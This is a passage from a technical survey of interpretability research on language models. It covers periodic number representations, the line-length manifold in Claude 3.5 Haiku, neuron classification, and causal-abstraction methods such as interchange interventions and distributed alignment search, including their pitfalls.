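To study the sum itself, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read its sine and cosine for periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They trained the probes only on ordinary addition but could then use them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, so these directions must affect the answer in all four tasks. The intervention had to enlarge the circles formed by each sine and cosine to ten times their normal size, which suggests the model also uses other information about the sum.

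A periodic pattern can also appear without being useful. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Writers use some kinds of number more than others, which is enough to produce the pattern.

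They then trained several models on identical text and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. An LSTM, an older type of network, was at chance, even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

A peak in a Fourier plot depends only on the average position of each group of numbers, such as those that end in 7. Even when the averages differ enough to produce a peak, the members of each group may be so spread out that the groups overlap and no linear classifier can separate them. Fu and colleagues proved that a peak can be arbitrarily large while such classifiers do hardly better than guessing. So the Fourier plots for GPT-J would be weak evidence without the patching experiments.

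### One curve instead of ten features

Outside arithmetic, population methods have helped explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in fixed-width text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found ten features that respond to the number of characters so far in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from 45 to 65, and so on. Haiku's average activations for the counts from 1 to 150 form a twisted curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variation. The ten features mark places along this curve, and the two or three active at a time specify a point between them.

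The curve shows that Haiku does not sort lines into ten length categories, although the list of features alone might suggest that it does. Gurnee and colleagues showed that the position on the curve affects the output. When they replaced the activation for 42 characters with those for other counts, this changed whether Haiku broke the line. The replacement worked even when they made it only within the six dimensions.

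The geometry also explains how the model predicts line breaks. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width. The match is closest when only a few characters remain. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary identified line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

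The curve has ripples, and the similarity between two counts falls, rises and falls again as they get further apart. The ripples resemble the false oscillations from PCA and have a related cause. Packing many points into a few dimensions while trying to keep each similar only to its neighbours produces ripples. Here the model itself has done much of the packing, and the ripples also appear in the directions that the features write.

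Gurnee and colleagues describe the many small features and connections in a dictionary as a "complexity tax" that the curve reduces. But they needed the features to find the curve. They first tried probing and patching without an attribution graph and made little progress, because they were testing for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly. Fitting a curve is easiest when the researcher already knows the variable and can order its values, but no one knows what the axis would be for a concept such as "harmful request".

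### Types of unit in language models

Attempts to classify every neuron in a language model provide some evidence on whether neurons fall into natural types. One scheme from 2024 defined roles such as raising or suppressing the scores of certain tokens. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that this scheme leaves 349,521 of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, over 99%, without a role. The paper's own classes, based on the relation between a neuron's input and output, cover every neuron. Complete coverage isn't evidence of natural types, though, because a researcher can divide any continuum into classes that leave nothing out.

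*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives each neuron a probability of belonging to each of four types: visual, text, multimodal and unknown. Only about 31% of neurons have a probability above 80% for any type. A typical unclear case might be 40% visual, 30% multimodal, 20% unknown and 10% text. Sorting each neuron by its most likely type would hide how close many of them are to a boundary between types.

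The results of Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, suggest that some neurons are special. They compared neurons in independently trained language models by running both models on the same ten million tokens of text. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart by correlation. Untrained networks had few matches. In trained ones, the number of matches grew with the number of neurons $x$ as

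$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

with an exponent $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by more than half.

The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for space, in which a model gives the most useful concepts their own neurons and mixes the others together in a way that differs between models. The two groups could still be the ends of a continuum, because the matching rule would produce two groups even without a gap between them. Applying the nearest-neighbour angle test to the neurons themselves would help check this.

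Sorting works better for the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues grouped by period. Each neuron writes to the circle that matches its pattern of activity, so the population description predicts the types. But these 28 neurons make up about 0.2% of their layer, and the researchers selected them because they contribute to addition.

### What the helix adds and what it leaves out

The population account helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of the model's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were not especially common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that the model fails to carry.

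They found a better explanation in the logits, which rise and fall with a period of 10. When GPT-J promotes 95, it also promotes 85 and 105. The logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high. In Llama3-8B, counting the heuristics that apply to a sum did not predict the model's errors. These results come from different models, but they suggest that describing the whole output can show which wrong answers are close competitors even when counting units cannot.

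The helix also accounts for much of what individual neurons respond to. With the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons intact and the rest set to their averages, the model could complete 80% of prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of these 4,587 neurons by the formula

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t\in\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\left[c_t\,t + \sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t}\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\right)\right]$$

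where they fitted the values of $c$ and $d$ separately for every neuron. Replacing the real inputs with these predictions kept about 75% of the performance that the same neurons achieve normally.

The formula has the same form for every neuron, but its 27 values are fitted separately for each one, which makes about 124,000 for the whole set. The sentence "GPT-J combines two helices" is short because it omits these values. Stopping the model from confusing 95 with 85 would require knowing which neurons favour each number and by how much. The four circles don't contain that information, because many different sets of neurons could produce the same geometry.

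The formula also covers only each neuron's input. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the logit lens to examine the outputs of the neurons that affect the answer most directly. These neurons usually promote and suppress numbers periodically, often with the same period as their input, but simple sine and cosine functions did not fit the patterns well.

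## Testing a summary by interchange interventions

Each kind of summary described so far implies a claim about what the network computes on the way to its answer. To test such a claim, researchers write it as a small program, change a value inside the program, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether the two outputs agree. If they agree for every change, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. The test is strict because the program predicts one particular output for each change. Researchers have used the test to look for a carried 1 in language models' addition, so far with little success.

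### From a program to a prediction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-step method. The researcher first writes a high-level model, which is a program with named variables. They then propose an alignment, which assigns a part of the network to each variable. Finally, they use interchange interventions to test whether each part behaves like its variable.

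The method of addition taught in schools can serve as the high-level model. For 47 + 38, the program adds 7 and 8, writes down 5, and sets a variable called "carry" to 1 because the sum is at least 10. It then adds 4, 3 and the carry to get 8, so the answer is 85. To test whether a certain part of a network holds the carry, a researcher needs another sum, such as 21 + 32, which has no carry:

1. Run the program on 21 + 32 and record the carry, which is 0.
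2. Run the program on 47 + 38 with the carry fixed at 0. The tens digit becomes 4 + 3 = 7, so the program predicts 75.
3. Run the network on 21 + 32 and store the activation of the part that is supposed to hold the carry.
4. Run the network on 47 + 38, replace that part's activation with the stored one, and see whether the answer is 75.

The step performed on the network is ordinary activation patching. Patching experiments often measure only how much the output changes, but this test succeeds only if the network gives the exact answer the summary predicts. If the pair of sums is well chosen, the network's answer also indicates what the copied part represents.

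| What the copied part holds | Answer to expect |
|---|---|
| The carry | 75 |
| The tens digit of the result | 55 |
| The last digit of the result | 83 |
| The whole result | 53 |
| Nothing relevant | 85 |

A linear probe would be worse at separating these cases because it might decode the carry from an activation that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which this happens.

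A later theory paper, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, defines the relation for interventions in general. In simplified notation, the requirement is

$$\tau\big(N_{i}(x)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

where $N_i(x)$ is the state of the network on input $x$ under the intervention $i$, and $H$ is the high-level model. The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of the program's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the program.

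### What an accuracy score means

Real networks rarely satisfy this equation every time, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network gives the predicted output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{\Pi\leftarrow s}(b) = H_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $b$ is the base input (47 + 38) and $s$ is the source input (21 + 32). $X$ is the variable, and $\Pi$ is the part of the network aligned with it. The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. If the base and the source were always the same input, the swap would change nothing, and the formula would give only the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the program agree.

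A score of 100% means the program correctly predicts the effect of every swap in the test. The program is then a correct description of the network at that level of detail, though another program might be too.

Lower scores are hard to interpret without knowing what an ineffective swap would score. Of the 100 combinations of two last digits, 45 produce a carry, so two random sums have the same carry 50.5% of the time ($0.45^2 + 0.55^2$). For those pairs the program predicts no change, so copying an irrelevant activation would count as a success. A score of 60% on random pairs is therefore poor, because if all the pairs with equal carries came out right, only about 19% of the others did.

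If the carry differs in every pair, a swap that has no effect scores zero. A score of 60% would then be good evidence that the part usually acts like the carry. The other 40% of swaps may fail because the network uses another method for some sums, or because the part holds only some of the information about the carry. The network's ordinary mistakes also lower the score, so some researchers leave out inputs that it gets wrong.

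### Why whole neurons can be the wrong place to look

A researcher can fail to find a variable by looking at neurons one at a time. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network whose hidden layer has two neurons. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1. The neurons' activations are

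$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

and the network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. It gets all four cases right.

Suppose a researcher aligns $h_1$ with the first input and $h_2$ with the second. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the program predicts "true", because the swap should change the first input to 1. In the network, the copied $h_1$ is 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

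The network does represent both inputs, but each neuron mixes them. Rotating the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ by 20° in the opposite direction gives coordinates exactly equal to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then rotates back, the neurons have activations of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network answers "true" as predicted. Polysemantic neurons in language models cause the same difficulty in thousands of dimensions, where nobody could guess the right rotation.

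### Learning the rotation

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduce in that paper, finds the rotation by gradient descent. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activation vectors at one place in the network for the base and the source. The method replaces $h_b$ with

$$h' = R^{T}\big(m\circ R h_s + (1-m)\circ R h_b\big)$$

where $R$ is a matrix that rotates a vector, and $R^T$ rotates it back. The mask $m$ is a list with a 1 for each of the $k$ rotated coordinates to copy from the source and a 0 for each one to keep. The symbol $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Training then looks for the rotation that minimizes

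$$\sum_{(b,s)} \text{CE}\big(H_{X\leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{h\leftarrow h'}(b)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network assigns high probability to the answer that the program predicts. Training changes only $R$, not the network's weights. The result is a $k$-dimensional subspace that can involve every neuron in the layer.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. Their program has one variable for whether the left pair matches and another for the right pair. DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. The best result from a search over groups of whole neurons was 60%, and replacing the learned directions with the nearest whole neurons gave 73%. (They measured these scores on the pairs used for training.)

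A subspace's label can be misleading even when its accuracy is perfect. Another experiment used a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car", and one variable in the program records whether the first word implies the second. DAS found a subspace for this variable with 100% accuracy. But a further rotation split the subspace into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with accuracy of up to 98%. BERT was storing the two words there and had not yet computed whether the first implies the second. The subspace for "the left pair matches" from the earlier experiment could not be split in this way.

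### Learning the number of dimensions

With DAS, the researcher has to choose $k$. For a vector with 1,024 entries, this could in principle take 1,024 training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, propose Boundless DAS, which learns the mask together with the rotation. The mask's $i$-th entry is

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

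where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The entry is close to 1 if $i$ lies between the boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$, and close to 0 otherwise. Training moves the boundaries while gradually lowering $\beta$, which makes the edges of the mask sharper. At the end, every entry is rounded to 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, and told it to answer "yes" if a price lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and "no" otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The four programs they compared all answer every question correctly, so Alpaca's right answers alone could not distinguish them. The table gives the best interchange accuracy at any layer and token position, next to the approximate score for a random rotation.

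| What the program computes on the way | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The evidence clearly favours the programs that check the price against the limits. The two best programs are compatible, because the one with a single variable checks the upper limit in its last step. Where the method found a variable, it occupied 5 to 10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about 200 to 400.

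The alignments also carried over to new questions. Wu and colleagues trained one on prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, and it scored 0.95 on prices between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. Another scored 0.83 after they changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". Such checks are needed because the search can find useful directions by accident. In a network with random weights, Boundless DAS reached accuracies of up to 69%, but these fell to zero on the same checks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) argues that training for a large effect can also exaggerate it.

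### Looking for the carry in language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) include the carry among the test variables of *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They looked for it in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B at two token positions, the end of the second number and the end of the prompt. They tried DAS with 16 dimensions, swapping the whole vector, and training a mask to select the best residual stream coordinates, principal components or sparse autoencoder features.

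For comparison, the table includes a variable from multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The variable is the position of the correct option, which the program works out before looking up the option's letter. Each cell gives the average interchange accuracy over layers in percent, followed by the best layer's accuracy.

| What is swapped | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama | Answer position, Llama |
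|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Selected coordinates | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) |
| Selected principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 53 (74) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) |
| Whole vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) |

DAS located the answer position well, but no method convincingly located the carry. Half of the addition pairs are random, and in the other half the carry always differs, so a swap with no effect would score about 25%. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as at chance and the Llama results as only faint signs of success.

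Even the 65% for Llama is weaker than it looks. One of the designed pairs copies the carry from 11 + 71 into 17 + 75. Without its carry, 17 + 75 would give 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so copying the tens digit, or even the whole answer, would count as finding the carry. If all the designed pairs are like this one, copying an activation that holds only the answer would succeed on all of them and on almost none of the random pairs, for a total of about 50%. Mueller and colleagues suspect the method found the tens digit, because the apparent success disappeared on random pairs.

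Later attempts have not done better on the carry. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition based on the benchmark. One team entered two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear functions during training. In Llama, both raised average accuracy from 58% to 70% for a variable that represents a city's country. Only the simpler extension has a result for the carry, 53% on average and 65% at best, almost the same as ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that very flexible methods may find variables that the network doesn't contain.

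*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a more carefully controlled search in four-digit addition. Swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer in every pair, so a swap that has no effect scores zero. Boundless DAS produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of new pairs for one version of the model and 12.5% for another.

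These failures fit the accounts of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-J, neither of which includes a step that carries a 1. But they don't prove that Llama has no carry variable, because DAS can miss a variable that the network represents nonlinearly, and nobody has searched every token position.

### When a supernode counts as a variable

The theory also gives a standard for groups of units. According to Geiger and colleagues, an alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of units, with no unit in more than one group, and matches each pattern of activity in the group to a value of the variable. They show that every alignment consists of three operations: ignoring some units, merging each remaining group into a single variable, and treating some of that variable's values as the same.

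They illustrate the operations with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden units, which never go below zero:

$$y_1 = \max(0,\,x_1-x_2) \qquad y_2 = \max(0,\,x_2-x_1) \qquad y_3 = x_1+x_2$$

The output is half the sum of the three units. For inputs 7 and 4, the units are 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues ignore $y_3$, merge $y_1$ and $y_2$, and reduce the merged variable to whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The program then outputs the larger number.

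That label fits every ordinary run, but it fails an interchange test. With 9 and 1 as the source input, $y_1$ is 8 and $y_2$ is 0. The first number is larger in both runs, so according to the program, copying these two units into the run on 7 and 4 should not change the output. Instead, the output becomes half of 8 + 0 + 11, or 9.5. The group holds the size of the difference as well as its sign, and the yes-or-no label omits the size, which affects the output. The group does count as a variable if its value is the difference between the numbers.

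A supernode in an attribution graph can fail in the same way. Suppose one is labelled "sum ends in 5". If the label is complete, copying the group's activations from 47 + 28 into 36 + 59 should leave the answer at 95, because both sums end in 5. If the answer moves towards 75, the group also holds information about the size of the sum. Causal scrubbing, a related method, makes many such replacements at once.

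A supernode made from one prompt also usually represents only one value of a variable. Turning off "sum ends in 5" leaves the program without a last digit, so it cannot predict an answer. The full variable is the last digit, and its group needs features for all ten digits. Likewise, "Texas" is one value of a variable for the state. Making Haiku answer "Sacramento" required finding the "California" features with another prompt.

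That experiment is close to an interchange intervention. Reversing a supernode's activations is not one, because no input produces negative activations, so the program has no value to match them. The repetition on Gemma also did more than a plain swap, because it amplified the California features. A plain swap may be too weak because the units outside the group still respond to the original prompt and keep supporting the original answer.

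The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B come closer to meeting the standard, because a plain swap often produced the intended answer. However, the groups included most of the neurons in a layer.

The autoencoder results in the benchmark suggest that choosing better features may not be enough. Mueller and colleagues trained the mask to select features that act as the variable, whereas grouping by hand involves no such training. For the answer position in Llama, the selected features still did worse than selected coordinates of the residual stream, possibly because the swap leaves the base input's reconstruction error in place. Any part of the variable that the features fail to capture would then keep its old value.

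## When the high-level account is itself a set of heuristics

The program used in an interchange test doesn't have to be a textbook algorithm. If a model adds up partial rules, a researcher can make those rules the program's variables and check whether swapping them changes the answer as predicted. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues took this approach in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, which examines how models answer questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"

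A model could convert both lengths to a common scale and compare the results. It could also compare the numbers and the units separately and let the two comparisons compete. Sasaki and colleagues call a cue a heuristic if following it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. "Choose the larger number" is a heuristic because it wrongly picks 110 cm.

### The quantity margin

The correct answer depends on a single value, the quantity margin:

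$$M = \log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s_1 - \log s_2$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the units in metres, and the logarithms are to base 10. A positive margin means the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

The two accounts group these terms differently. Converting to a common scale gives 0.04 for 110 cm and 0.08 for 1.2 m, a difference of −0.04. Comparing numbers and units separately gives 1.96 in favour of 110 cm and 2 in favour of 1.2 m, which again totals −0.04. A model that did either calculation exactly would never make a mistake. The accounts differ in which intermediate values the model should contain, and in which mistakes it should make if those values are approximate.

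Sasaki and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped as the margin approached zero. In one set of results, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75 to 79% when the ratio was less than about 1.6 (a margin within 0.2 of zero).

### Predicting the model's preferences

To find out which cues explain these mistakes, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly a model prefers one answer over another as the difference between the answers' average token log-probabilities. They fitted weighted sums of cues to this preference on 20,000 comparisons and tested the predictions on 5,000 new ones. The table shows the share of variance explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

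| Cues | All comparisons | Margin within 0.2 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| True quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each length on a common scale, as thresholds | 0.713 | 0.027 |
| Number and unit differences, exact values | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Number and unit differences, direction only | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Number and unit differences, as thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| All heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |

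A threshold cue is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the first number is more than 100 times the second. The direction-only cues are coarser, since they depend only on which number is larger and which unit is larger. They therefore predict the same preference for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, although the correct answer changes. Near the boundary, the direction-only cues predict the model's preferences far better than the true margin does. The full set of cues does slightly worse there than the direction-only cues, perhaps because the weights were fitted to all comparisons.

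But a weighted sum is a poor way to test the true margin, because it assumes that a margin of 4 produces twice the preference of a margin of 2, whereas a model might be equally confident in both. Sasaki and colleagues therefore repeated the test after passing each cue through an S-shaped function. Over all comparisons, the true margin then explained slightly more than the number and unit differences (0.827 against 0.816). Near the boundary, it still explained only 0.091, compared with 0.731 for the differences.

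They also replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network. With only the margin as input, this network explained 0.865 of the variance overall and 0.356 near the boundary. With the two lengths on a common scale, it explained barely more, 0.873 and 0.359. With the number difference and the unit difference, it explained 0.957 and 0.736. The network could calculate the margin from either pair of inputs, so the improvement must come from knowing how much of the margin is due to the numbers and how much to the units. This is stronger evidence than the scores in the table.

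The direction-only cues, which are the coarsest, worked less well when the comparisons could mix metric and imperial lengths. They explained 0.703 of the variance, less than the true margin's 0.777, and scored −0.060 near the boundary. The threshold cues still did better than the margin, with 0.851 overall and 0.303 near the boundary. The results also cover only models that answer immediately. A reasoning version of Qwen3-4B often wrote out the unit conversion before answering.

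### Swapping the number cue and the unit cue

These fits relate the cues to the model's output. To look for the cues inside the model, Sasaki and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn one subspace for the number difference and another for the unit difference. They took the two values from different source questions. For example, if one source has the numbers 300 and 2, and the other has centimetres on the left and metres on the right, the differences are 2.18 and −2. These add up to 0.18, so the program predicts that the model will choose the left-hand quantity. The predicted answer differed from the original one in half of the tests, so chance was 50%.

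The swaps worked best at the last token of the second unit. Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer in 89.1% of tests when the researchers swapped subspaces for the number difference and the unit difference. This result is for matched examples, averaged over three layers. The figure was 80.8% with subspaces for the two lengths on a common scale, 80.5% with the number difference and each unit separately, and 77.7% with both numbers and both units separately. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers exchanged the roles of the two learned subspaces or used random rotations. The number and unit differences also gave the highest accuracy in the other models tested and with subspaces of other sizes.

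The experiment supports the division into numbers and units, but it doesn't test whether the cues are coarse. The program adds the two differences exactly, so a model that calculated both without error would also pass. The evidence for coarse cues comes from the regressions. Finding a subspace for the number difference also doesn't prove that the model has already done the subtraction. If the model stores the two logarithms along separate directions, their difference is also a direction, and a rotation can find it. The search in BERT went wrong in a similar way, finding a relation between two words when the model had stored only the words.

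Sasaki and colleagues conclude only that number and unit cues fit better than the other accounts on their list. The 80.8% for the common scale is well above chance, so the study doesn't rule out conversion.

### Different programs for different inputs

The weighted sum uses the same cues for every question, but a network may use different methods for different inputs. In that case, each method's program would get a mediocre average score, even if it were exactly right for some inputs.

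Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using a version of GPT-2 Small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One candidate program adds the first two numbers and then the third, and another adds the last two and then the first. Each program was only a partly accurate description of the computation in the model's middle layers.

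A combined causal model assigns each input to one of several programs. In one illustration, the model adds three numbers, and the first number determines how. If it is 3 or less, the model adds the first two numbers and then the third. If it is between 4 and 6, the model adds the last two and then the first. Otherwise, it adds all three in one step. The intermediate value is therefore 7 for 2 + 5 + 9 and 11 for 5 + 2 + 9.

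To find a good assignment, Pîslar and colleagues test each program on every pair of inputs, swapping in both directions. For each program, they start with the inputs that succeed with the most others and keep adding inputs as long as the average accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. The program that covers the most inputs keeps them, and the procedure repeats with the rest. Any inputs left over go to a trivial program whose only variable is the final answer. That program is always accurate but explains nothing, so the strength of the combined model is the share of inputs that avoid it:

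$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{|\text{all inputs}|}$$

Strength falls as the required accuracy rises. In a second task, GPT-2 Small evaluated 64 logical expressions built from "not", "and" and "or". At a required accuracy of 100%, single programs covered at most half of the expressions, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. At 80%, each program on its own covered all the expressions, so their scores no longer differed.

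Choosing the inputs after seeing which swaps succeed can make a program look more accurate than it is. Geiger and colleagues took the same risk earlier when they searched for the largest set of inputs on which a program holds without exception. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a safeguard by training a classifier to predict which new inputs the program will hold on.

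Gemma-2-2B-Instruct received ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and a question about who had filled the cup. The high-level program proposed to explain its answers first finds the relevant statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed the swap test in both directions, but the successes were concentrated on the first three positions and the last. Swaps were 90% accurate on new inputs selected by a rule based on position alone, and 98% accurate on those selected by a classifier that used autoencoder features. So "the model looks up the position" summarizes the computation well near the start and at the end of the list, but not in the middle.

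Li and colleagues also tested a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B for the language spoken in a city. Its accuracy was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace can score well within such a group without representing language at all. They conclude that the subspace fails to represent language in general.

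Combined models suit a network that switches between methods. They are less suitable for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, where many heuristics contribute to the same answer at once. A program that adds its cues, like the one for quantities, is closer to that mechanism.

### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

A swap can produce the predicted answer by a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units and its output are

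$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third unit passes information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher copies the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap has used variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second one, which makes the direction seem to hold the input.

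Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that first mention Mary and John and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary", and it uses the order in which the two names first appear. The researchers used alignment search to find a direction for this order inside the MLP of layer 8. Swapping that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, although swapping the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. After the researchers took out the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. Swapping a direction in the residual stream instead removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model on average came to prefer the wrong name, and it still removed 127.5% after the same correction.

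In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this correction can also reject a good direction. In the copying network, the third unit does carry the signal, but when they remove the ineffective part from its direction, copying from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

But this figure depends on leaving the corrected direction shorter than length 1, the usual length for a swap. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5. Rescaling the corrected version of the misleading direction does the same, because this network has only one output and both corrected directions point the same way. The example therefore doesn't show that the correction rejects good directions, and the copying network is too simple to test the correction.

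Wu and colleagues make a better argument about GPT-2, where the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure, not as a convincing illusion. Makelov and colleagues had already responded to this kind of argument, saying that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

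The remaining disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues regard dormant pathways as facts about the network's geometry that a method ought to discover. That is reasonable for someone who wants to control the model, but a summary of how the model normally reaches its answers should leave out a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs. A simple check for such pathways is to swap the whole component as well as the subspace, which would have revealed the problem in GPT-2. Sasaki and colleagues intervened on hidden states between layers, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer such illusions, but Sasaki's random rotations don't test for dormant pathways.

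### Alignments that can fit anything

Alignment search normally allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this limit, almost any algorithm is an abstraction of almost any network that solves the task. The theorem assumes at most countably many inputs, that every layer keeps enough information to tell them apart, and that each layer has some state that can produce each output. The network must also have enough neurons in the right order to match the steps of the algorithm.

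For example, in the comparison of lengths, suppose that a layer stores only the two numbers and their units. A complicated reversible alignment function could calculate the margin from them and put it in one coordinate. After a swap, the function could convert the new margin back into numbers and units for two lengths with that margin. The network would then give the predicted answer every time, even though the alignment function had calculated the margin.

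Sutter and colleagues then trained such functions on real networks. On the task with Mary and John, the functions reached near-perfect accuracy in Pythia language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer function aligned the two almost perfectly at every stage of training, while rotations came close only once the model had learned the task.

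These functions also worked on new sentences with familiar names, so testing on new sentences alone did not expose the problem. They failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. This suggests that the alignment had not found a real variable for the order of the names, because an alignment that had found one should work with any names.

Philosophers had a similar problem defining when a physical system carries out a computation. If any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, far too many systems qualify. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) agree that we need to say which mappings are admissible, and propose to approach the question through generalization and prediction.

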